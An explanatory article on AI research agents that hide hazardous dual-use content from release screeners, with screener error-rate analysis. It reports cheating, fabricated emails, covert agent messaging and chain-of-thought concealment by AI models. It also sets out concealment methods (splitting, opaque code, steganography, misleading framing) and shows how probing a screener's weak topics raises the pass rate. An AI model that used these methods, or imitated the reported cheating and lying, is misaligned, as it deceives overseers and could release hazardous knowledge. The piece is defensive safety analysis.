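# AI research agents that hide hazardous content from pre-release review

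## Contained research agents and the review of what they release

A contained research agent is an AI system that does research in a computing environment cut off from outside networks. It can read a stored library, write and run programs, and draft papers. A paper or program can leave the environment only after passing the release review, which comprises all the automated and human checks on it. One part of the review, the screener, judges whether an output contains information that could help someone do serious harm. This arrangement lets people use the research of a system they do not fully trust, but they must rely heavily on the review, especially if the agent itself tries to get something harmful past it.

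Parts of this arrangement already exist, but separately. Since October 2026, OpenAI has trained its most capable models without live internet access, in an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the barriers: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. OpenAI regards complete isolation as unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* explains. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that physically separating the data centres would mean stationing research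 teams at sites around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. OpenAI's safety reviews determine when a model may move from research to staff use and then to the public, rather than which papers and programs may leave, as a release review would.

National laboratories are the nearer precedent for reviews of the second sort. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where research can involve classified and controlled data. DeBardeleben counts release review among the procedures institutions use to manage their software, and thinks cheap machine-written code could disrupt those procedures.

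### What automated research produces

One release of mathematical results suggests how much reviewers might have to read. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication OpenAI withdrew three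 manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

None of this work needed a laboratory. As DeBardeleben points out, in mathematics and parts of computer science the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive test all fit inside a computer, so these fields are well suited to a contained agent. Machine learning research is another such field. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, writes code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. Its makers submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold, a modest result compared with what followed. The system was not contained, because it searched the live web for related work, but it produced what a release review would receive, a paper and the code behind it.

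OpenAI took outside advice on how to publish its mathematics. Its announcement covers citations, exposition and revisions but describes no check for dangerous content, and most pure mathematics has little need for one. An agent that worked on pathogens or software security would need one, and if it produced work at this rate, people could not read it all. DeBardeleben warns that agents may produce claims faster than scientists can check them, with only a small fraction getting human attention. A screener would therefore have to be largely automatic, with people reading what it flags and perhaps a sample of the rest.

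### Dual-use content

The screener looks for dual-use content, which is information with legitimate uses that could also substantially help someone planning serious harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the word "dual-use" to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In the same document, OpenAI expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science and engineering, including work in those areas. A rule that withheld everything on these subjects would defeat much of the agent's purpose.

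The best-known dispute over publishing such content concerned bird flu. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Madison, Wisconsin, each produced a virus derived from the H5N1 strain that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 seldom infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's submitted one to *Nature*. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let a reader repeat the work.

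Supporters of full publication argued that health agencies needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics replied that the details would be just as useful to someone who wanted to start a pandemic. One compromise was to send the full text only to people with a good reason to see it, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified. Flu researchers paused this line of work in January 2012. In March the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared with their methods by the end of June.

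Everyone in that dispute knew which passages were at issue, the authors had described their work openly, and the experts had months to think, but the experts still disagreed. A release review has to make the same kind of judgement about hundreds of papers at a time, and the author may not have put the relevant passages where a reader will find them.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described the underlying difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else, and wants the work done without any of the data reaching the program's owner. He called the task of constraining the service in this way the confinement problem. He also saw that a leak is worse than an ordinary malfunction because it will generally leave no sign, whereas a customer who receives wrong answers can use them to claim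 his money back.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and similar records that the service can write and an outsider can read, at once or later. Covert channels are side effects that nobody meant for communication, such as the load a program puts on a shared machine. OpenAI's test agents found one in 2026, through the timing of shared hardware. Legitimate channels are the things the service is supposed to send, which Shmatikov calls "declared outputs" in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Lampson's example was the bill. The service's owner has to get a copy, so a dishonest service could use it to tell him something about the customer's data.

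If a bill's form allows *N* different bills, the one that arrives can carry at most log₂ *N* bits of information, or about ten bits for 1,000 possible amounts. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. A research paper could leak far more, because the number of acceptable papers that could report a given result is astronomically large, as is the number of programs that could do a given job. This count gives only an upper limit, though, and a paper also has to make sense as a paper.

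His simplest remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program makes no calls on any other program. He thought this sufficient but quite impractical. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed a rule he called masking, under which the caller determines everything the program puts into them. A bill can be masked by handling it like a purchase order. The vendor publishes the prices, the customer computes the bill, and the vendor may refuse the job. Masking has no full equivalent for research, because the people who run the agent want the paper for what they could not have written beforehand. They can fix its format or ask for only a yes or a no, but each such restriction makes the result less useful as it shrinks the channel. Sealing the network closes many routes out of the environment, but the release channel stays open because the agent is run for what it releases.

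Reviewers of a research agent are worse off in one respect than Lampson's customer, who knew what the secret was because he had supplied it. A research agent may work out a hazardous finding on its own inside the environment. In that case there is no list of secrets to check its papers against, so a person or an automated system has to judge what the papers mean.

In another respect, reviewers may be better off. Hidden content does harm only if it reaches a recipient, the person or system outside the environment that would find and use it. In the 1973 problem, the recipient is the service's owner, who could have agreed with its programmer on how to read a message hidden in the bill. A contained research agent may have no such partner, and it cannot easily find one once it is contained. How much this protects depends on how the content is hidden. It protects less against a hazardous method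 under a dull title, which any reader with the right training could use, than against a secret message, which is useful only to someone who knows how to read it.

### How hazardous content gets into a paper

An agent may include hazardous detail unknowingly. It describes a method in full because good papers are reproducible, and does not recognise what else the method could be used for. Nothing in such a paper hinders the reviewer, because the detail appears in the expected section and in the field's usual vocabulary.

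A user may instead have asked for the hazardous detail. In that case the agent is following instructions, and the evidence begins with the request, which predates the paper. Reviewers who keep records of instructions can check those as well as the output. A user can word the request deceptively or ask for the result to be disguised, but there is still an instruction to find.

An agent that deliberately hides hazardous content for its own reasons may leave no such record. This would normally be scheming, which means pursuing goals the developers did not intend while hiding this from them. Agents have already got around barriers. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes how a model in training reached an outside chatbot in September 2026. But getting out of an environment is a different act from disguising what a paper contains.

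Deliberate hiding differs from unknowing inclusion of hazardous content because the author adapts to the check. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists the fact that "nature is honest" among the advantages of science as a field for AI. Experiments may be noisy and hard to interpret, but the physical world does not plan to mislead anyone, whereas intelligent agents in business, politics, cybersecurity and war may. A screener reading papers whose authors included hazardous content unknowingly is in something like the scientist's position. If the author is hiding it deliberately, the screener faces a cybersecurity problem, even though the material still looks like science.

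A screener can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a hazardous output that it passes, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless output that it flags. Making a given screener stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, which add up over many papers. A screener that flagged 5% of harmless papers would send human readers about 36 from a batch the size of OpenAI's. Reading them takes time and delays some findings, but a miss is harder to undo. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty proof the next day with little lost, but withdrawing a hazardous paper doesn't remove the copies that other people already have.

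Suppose, for illustration, that a screener misses one hazardous paper in twenty when tested on papers written without the screener in mind. That figure is a fair estimate of how often it would miss similar content included unknowingly, but it is unreliable for an agent that can choose which paper to write. If the agent could privately test twenty drafts against a good imitation of the screener, and each draft had an independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real drafts resemble one another, which would lower that number, while an agent that learned from its failures could raise it. An agent that can't rehearse has to submit its first attempt for real, and if the one-in-twenty figure still held, the screener would catch it 95% of the time. Catching it would also give reviewers a reason to recheck everything else the agent has written.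 The chance of hazardous content passing review therefore depends a good deal on how much the agent knows about the screener and whether it can practise.

An agent can conceal hazardous content in four ways. It can divide the content among several documents, so that a screener reading them one at a time never sees it all together. It can write code whose effect is unclear on reading, because the effect may depend on inputs and conditions that the code does not show. It can use steganography, hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text or data that gives a reviewer no reason to look further. Or it can state a hazardous finding openly but frame it in a harmless way that leads the reader to overlook its dangerous use.

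## How dual-use screeners read papers and code, and how often they err

Reading every output closely would take too much work, so designers of screeners usually run simple checks first and save more demanding ones for the papers that remain. A program first searches each paper for listed terms, such as the names of pathogens and laboratory techniques, and drops papers that contain none from further screening. A language model reads the rest and scores them against written criteria, such as whether the work would make a pathogen spread more easily. Any paper that scores above a chosen threshold goes to human experts, who can release it, ask for changes or hold it back.

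A term list gives the same result every time, but it cannot distinguish a study of a pathogen from a history of the epidemic it caused, and it misses dangerous ideas expressed in unfamiliar words. A language model can take meaning into account but is less consistent. Experts can correct false alarms from either, but they never see papers dropped at an earlier stage, so misses accumulate. If the term list keeps 98% of hazardous papers and the model flags 97% of those, the experts can stop at most about 95% of all hazardous papers.

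The same stages can process code, since a language model can read a program as text. A term list is less useful for code because programmers choose their own names for things. Neither of the two best sources of figures, the 2026 scan of biology preprints and Anthropic's work on its chatbot classifiers, includes an error rate for research code.

### Where the criteria come from

For biology, much of the wording comes from US policy on dual-use research. The 2024 version defined dual-use research of concern as life sciences work that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification. The White House rescinded that policy on 5 May 2025, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). It had been due to take effect the next day, and research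 institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The executive order allowed 120 days for a revision or replacement, but it took more than fourteen months.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and making it resistant to treatment.

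The government describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, which also makes the policy harder to automate. A list of agents can be used directly as search terms, but the policy relies on people to judge whether an experiment is likely to produce one of the seven outcomes. Research counts as having the potential for an outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with more than a trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Institutions proposing such research must set up a panel of at least five people with the right expertise. A single national body then reviews any project an agency is considering for funding, within 90 days where practicable.

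The policy gives operators of a contained research agent very little guidance. It mainly covers funding and laboratory work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The ordinary rules start to apply when someone proposes to make what the computer designed. For publication, the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts of this kind. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, adds in its summary of the policy that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

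The operators would therefore have to write their own criteria for computational results, perhaps starting from the seven outcomes. Participants in the workshop that the National Academies reported on favoured a tiered system in which low-risk computational work circulates freely and higher-risk work triggers further assessment and possibly restrictions. They also thought criteria designed for laboratory experiments would need extending.

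Even the laboratory rules were unfinished when the policy came out. Federal agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to publish guidance. Projects that might fall under the ban were to stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### A scan of 52,713 preprints

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the automated stages on real papers. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They filtered these with a list of terms that drew on the 2024 US policy, by then rescinded, and on the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. This left 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.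 They gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

The model scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered established categories of dual-use research and three covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The researchers devised the other five to pick out practical detail such as production methods. They ran the model three times on every paper, changing the order of the criteria, and flagged a paper if its average score on any one criterion reached 3. Of the 1,000 papers, 232 were flagged: 142 on the pandemic criteria, 114 on the dual-use categories and 53 on practical detail, with some papers flagged in more than one group.

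The 23.2% is a share of the papers that the term list had already picked out. If the same rate held for all 2,361 of them, about 550 would be flagged, or 1% of the whole collection. The false alarm rate is unknown, because the researchers had no large-scale human check of whether the flagged papers were hazardous. A study of bat coronavirus spillover averaged above 3 on three of their criteria. They regarded the study's goal as legitimate and did not accuse its authors of negligence, and an expert reviewer might well have released it.

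Misses are even harder to estimate from this study. As a check, the researchers scored 500 random preprints that the term list had dropped. These averaged 0.02 across the criteria, against 1.16 for the papers it had kept, so the list clearly separated relevant from irrelevant work. But the list dropped about 50,000 preprints in all. Even if none of the 500 sampled was hazardous, up to 0.6% of those dropped could be (at 95% confidence), or about 300 papers.

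Scores depended heavily on the model. The average of 1.16 came from GPT-4.1, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave the same kept papers an average of only 0.19. A score of 3 evidently means something different from each model, so anyone who swaps one model for another has to set the threshold again.

GPT-4.1 did not always agree with itself either. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

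α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. The usual advice is to draw firm conclusions only at 0.80 or above, and tentative ones from 0.67. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria, but the highest was 0.797 before rounding, so none reached the threshold for firm conclusions. The two lowest scores were for details of how to obtain a dangerous agent and how to turn it into a weapon, which are among the things a release review most needs to recognise. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to loose definitions, and they have not yet validated those criteria against any outside standard. Better agreement would not show that the model's judgments are correct, since a model can make the same mistake three times.

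The study's biggest limitation is that the model saw only titles and abstracts, while the details that would help someone repeat dangerous work are usually in the methods section, the supplements or the code. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the models available at the end of 2026, and a current one might score more consistently. The study is good evidence that such a screener can sort tens of thousands of papers, but it does not establish either error rate.

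### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published firmer numbers on the related problem of stopping its chatbot Claude from giving out information that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma (a different Sharma), Tong and colleagues (2025) described categories of forbidden and permitted content in ordinary language, had a language model generate examples of each, and used the examples to train classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. Including the permitted categories improved protection by over 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry more precisely.

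One classifier checks the user's request, and a second checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it. At each step, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold. Release reviewers have an easier job in this respect because they can read the whole paper before judging it.

The researchers chose thresholds that blocked the most attempts to extract forbidden material while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. For example, they allowed false alarms on ordinary multi-turn conversations to rise by at most half a percentage point. An earlier prototype with stricter settings had refused about 44% of user traffic, too much for any company to accept. The 2025 version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, according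 to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%.

Most people do not ask a chatbot about advanced chemistry, so everyday traffic is an easy test for classifiers. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also tested their classifiers on harmless exam questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. The researchers think judging complex technical text may take more understanding than their classifiers had. In support of this, they found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms for the same level of protection.

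A contained research agent would write at the level of GPQA or above, so the 26% figure is the more relevant warning. It comes from a small 2025 model tested on short questions rather than whole papers, so it should not be read as a forecast.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the system needs by screening traffic first with a linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes as it writes, and it adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a trained classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores decided the outcome. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 2025, in a shadow trial where its decisions did not affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's.

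In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of the systems, false alarms fell only modestly, from 0.073% of production traffic for the previous generation to that 0.05%, and the real gain was in cost. The drop looks much larger when they compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The 0.05% is also a figure for general traffic, and they mention that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the trained classifiers did.

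Their newer classifier reads an answer together with the request that led to it, because some answers make sense only in context. This approach would also suit a release review, where reviewers could give the screener the agent's assignment and working notes along with the finished paper.

### What a flag is worth

How much these error rates matter depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are hazardous. Suppose the screener reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are hazardous, and catches 95% of the hazardous ones. The 95% figure is close to the share of attacks that the 2025 classifiers blocked in Anthropic's automated tests. On average, the screener flags 9.5 of the 10. If it also flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless outputs, it raises about 200 false alarms. The experts then receive about 209 outputs, of which under 5% are hazardous.

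In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of hazardous outputs that the screener catches and *f* the false alarm rate, then

hazardous share of flags = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With hazards this rare, *f* dominates the result. The middle column below counts all flagged outputs, hazardous or not.

| False alarm rate | Outputs flagged | Hazardous share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05%, as on Claude's general traffic in 2026 | about 15 | 66% |
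| 2% | about 209 | 4.5% |
| 26%, as on graduate-level chemistry in 2025 | about 2,607 | 0.4% |

The base rate of one in a thousand is invented, and nobody knows the right figure for a contained research agent. If hazards were ten times as common, about a third of the flags from a screener with 2% false alarms would be correct. The base rate is presumably higher for an agent working on pathogens than for one working on number theory, so the same screener could be useful in one field and produce too many false alarms to be useful in another.

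The expected number of misses is the same in every row. On average, 0.5 of the ten hazardous outputs get through, and if misses are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. Spot checks are a poor way to find misses. The new US policy lets the national review body audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work is not of concern. A similar audit here would require reading about 2,450 of the outputs that the screener had passed, and would have a one-in-four chance of finding any particular miss. Audits may still deter human researchers from making false declarations, but it is less clear that they would deter an AI agent.

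Adding a second automated check would reduce the experts' workload if they read only the papers that both checks flag. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 209 flags to about 13, of which 69% would be hazardous. But the two checks together would catch only 90% of hazardous outputs, and their mistakes are hard to make independent when developers train both on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues had some success combining different kinds of check. Their probe's scores were less closely related to a trained classifier's than two trained classifiers' scores were to each other, and averaging the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

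### How much people can read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text human overseers would have to review if AI companies automated their research. Ten thousand agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would write about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people working full time and reading 250 words a minute would read about 10⁸ words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the agents' output.

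Those figures overstate the workload of a release review because they count everything the agents write, including reasoning and discarded attempts, and only finished papers and code would come up for release. A well-staffed panel could at least sort through a batch the size of OpenAI's mathematics release, since even at a 26% false alarm rate it would receive only 188 papers.

However, checking a paper for hazards takes longer than reading it. If an expert needs four hours per paper, the 209 flags in the earlier example would take about 840 hours, or five months of one person's working time. The 2,607 flags would take more than 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five people. If every member of a five-person panel read each flagged paper, as they might under the US policy, the total hours would be five times as high. People with the right expertise are scarce and have their own research to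 do.

Long before AI could write papers, the NSABB, the board that advised on the bird flu manuscripts, produced tools to help reviewers assess sensitive research before researchers shared it. It intended the tools only for work that somebody had already judged to be dual-use research of concern, not for every abstract, talk and manuscript. This makes sense when researchers are candid about their work. With an agent that might be hiding something, the preliminary judgement is the weak point, because the experts see only the work that has already been flagged.

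Tired reviewers also make mistakes. Lermen argues that people who watch a competent automated process gradually stop double-checking it, and that false alarms make them complacent. A reviewer would find one hazardous paper in about every 22 flags in the 2% case, and one in about every 274 in the 26% case. Someone who has cleared hundreds of harmless chemistry papers may not read the next one very carefully. If the experts wrongly released a tenth of the hazardous papers that reached them, the review as a whole would stop 85.5% of hazardous papers rather than 95%.

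### Why an average miss rate misleads

These calculations apply the 5% miss rate equally to every hazardous paper. Anthropic's tests suggest that screeners' miss rates vary much more from case to case. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions past the same early version of the classifiers. Only four of the testers' reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the question that was hardest to get answered, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

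A screener's average miss rate can be far lower than its miss rate on particular topics. For example, a screener that misses 1% of hazardous papers on nine-tenths of the topics in its test set and 41% on the remaining tenth would have an average miss rate of 5%. An author who knows which topics are in that tenth, and writes only about them, would get hazardous papers past the same screener 41% of the time.

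An agent would first have to find the tenth where the screener is weak, but it might be able to guess well without access to the screener. The bioRxiv study's criteria, instructions and scoring rules are public, and an agent with a stored library of scientific papers may have read them. It may also know from its training which subjects language models judge badly. The operators need a red team, people or systems assigned to make the screener fail, to estimate how often such an agent would succeed, because few authors in a random sample of past papers were trying to make it fail.

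## Evidence that AI agents conceal what they do

A red team can estimate how often an agent would get hazardous content past a screener if it tried. Whether an agent would try, and for whom, is a separate matter. The case for expecting it rests on four premises:

1. The agent has a reason to get the content out, or at least to get its paper past the review.
2. It recognises that its work will go through a review.
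3. It can conceal the content well enough to pass.
4. It expects a recipient who will find the content and use it.

If each premise had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%. But they are probably not independent, since an agent with a strong reason to hide something would also look harder for signs of a review. Some harm needs only the first three premises, because a stranger could find a hazardous passage that an agent had played down just to get its paper accepted.

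The evidence below comes mostly from AI agents that cheated on tasks and covered it up. None of the incidents or tests involved an agent hiding dual-use content from a release review. That is weak reassurance, because hardly anyone yet runs such a review on an AI agent's research, and successful concealment would go unrecorded.

### Hiding things for a score

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated check scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the check has a flaw, exploiting it can earn the same reward as doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the best-documented reason for an agent to conceal what it does.

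How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December, the safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If each of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's mathematics release had offered one such opportunity to cheat, an agent would have cheated about 6 times at the lowest of these rates and about 450 times at the highest.

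Cheating rates depend a good deal on the scenario. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the best result was Opus 5.5's 11% chance of cheating, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its capability evaluations, as it reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. All five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

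An agent can take a shortcut and admit it, so cheating rates don't measure concealment. But agents also mislead people to raise their scores. The startup Andon Labs had Google's Gemini 4 Argon run a simulated vending-machine business, scored by its final bank balance. Argon fabricated confirmation emails and lied to suppliers, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026). When a customer asked for a refund on a faulty item, Argon reasoned in writing that paying would lower the balance and therefore its score, and decided to ignore the request.

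In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated through a service it provided for another purpose. This happened during the incident that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents were trying to succeed on a cybersecurity test, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of time to spend on it. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the hardest 22%.

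OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the episode. Both groups told *Fortune* that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and put nearly all their effort into convincing an automated scorer that they had obtained them legitimately. This is the closest parallel so far to an agent trying to get its output past a release review, although these agents were hiding how they got their answers, whereas a research agent would be hiding what its paper contains.

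### Hiding things for other reasons

An agent that hides something to get its paper accepted is not necessarily scheming. The distinction is blurred, since developers do not intend agents to score well by cheating either, but it matters to reviewers because the two kinds of agent would make different trade-offs. An agent that only wants acceptance does not care whether the hazardous detail is published. It loses nothing by omitting the detail or pointing it out to reviewers if the paper would still be accepted. It gains from disguising the detail only if including it raises the paper's score, perhaps because the grader rewards methods that others can reproduce. A scheming agent that wants the detail released might accept a lower score to include it.

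There is less evidence of agents acting on motives of their own. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. In some of the case studies, the model went against the user's instructions for its own reasons, such as protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Neither motive involves spreading dangerous knowledge.

In a November 2025 Anthropic paper, an experimental model trained on real coding environments began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*. A model that cooperates with malicious actors could have both a reason to release hazardous content and someone to release it to.

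A later Anthropic experiment points to a narrower effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that in August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated readily, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on matters unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot until the researchers added a prompt saying it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

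That exception is a problem for release reviews. If an agent's score depends on whether its papers pass, the review is a clearly visible grader, and a model trained this way would be least trustworthy there. Qi and colleagues deliberately built an extreme case, so their result does not show that ordinary models would behave this way, but it suggests that operators should keep the review's verdicts out of the agent's score.

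### Recognising the review

The operators of a contained research agent might tell it about the review. Even when they aren't told, current models often notice that someone is checking them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. On one test, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes studied.

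These figures count only the suspicions that the models wrote down, so they may understate how often models recognise a test. The models also suspected tests in real use, presumably mistakenly. An agent that does this might treat every paper as if someone will check it, which would be correct in a sealed environment.

thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety documents, judges Argon's awareness of evaluation to be much higher than before. He quotes it deciding against an exploit because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon did the right thing, but the reason it wrote down concerned its reputation rather than the harm.

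It is therefore reasonable to assume that an agent can recognize when its work will be reviewed, and operators should not count on keeping the review secret. But the agent would need to know much more than that to get hazardous content through the review.

### The ability to conceal

Developers read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task, for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the chain of thought as well. During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in its writing, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. If the shortcuts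 themselves also increased by 26%, the number that the model took silently roughly quadrupled.

In a similar Google run where the thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, the model wrote about hacks roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacks in the affected run. That run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google avoids training directly against its monitors so that the chain of thought stays informative.

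Nobody intended to teach that model to hide anything, and its behaviour can be explained without assuming that it had a plan. The same thing could happen with a research agent trained to produce papers that the screener passes. The agent might improve partly by leaving hazards out and partly by making them harder to see, and its operators would see fewer flags in either case.

Models also leave things out without that pressure. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked how often they mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often made up justifications for those answers. Leaving out a hint is weaker evidence of deception than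 making up a justification. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence a model's written steps even when the model never mentions it.

According to thezvi, Google could not rule out that Argon, without added safeguards, was approaching a capability level at which a model could undermine or evade human oversight. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. In work for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

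These studies concern what models do and how they explain it. To hide a hazardous finding in a paper, an agent would also need to predict what an expert reader would notice and keep the content usable while hiding it. None of the measurements above tests those skills. A model that can write a publishable paper presumably has some of this ability, but how much is unknown.

### Who would receive it

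The best evidence on recipients comes from the July incident, in which agents sent messages to other agents. According to Forlini, METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had sent a total of 70,000 messages. These agents were working on the same set of tasks and could use one another's tips immediately. They could also tell that their messages were being read, because other agents replied.

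An AI agent whose paper leaves a sealed environment has much less information to work with. It gets no reply, and it cannot choose who reads the paper or learn whether anyone acted on it. An obvious recipient is a user who asked for the content beforehand. Another possibility is a copy of the same model outside the environment, since people use AI systems to read scientific literature. The copy might interpret a passage much as the agent did, but it would need a reason to look for hidden content and a reason to act on it.

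This is the weakest of the four premises for content that only a particular reader could recover. Operators can help keep it weak by controlling what they add to the agent's library. For example, if they added later papers that built on the agent's work, the agent would learn that someone was reading its work.

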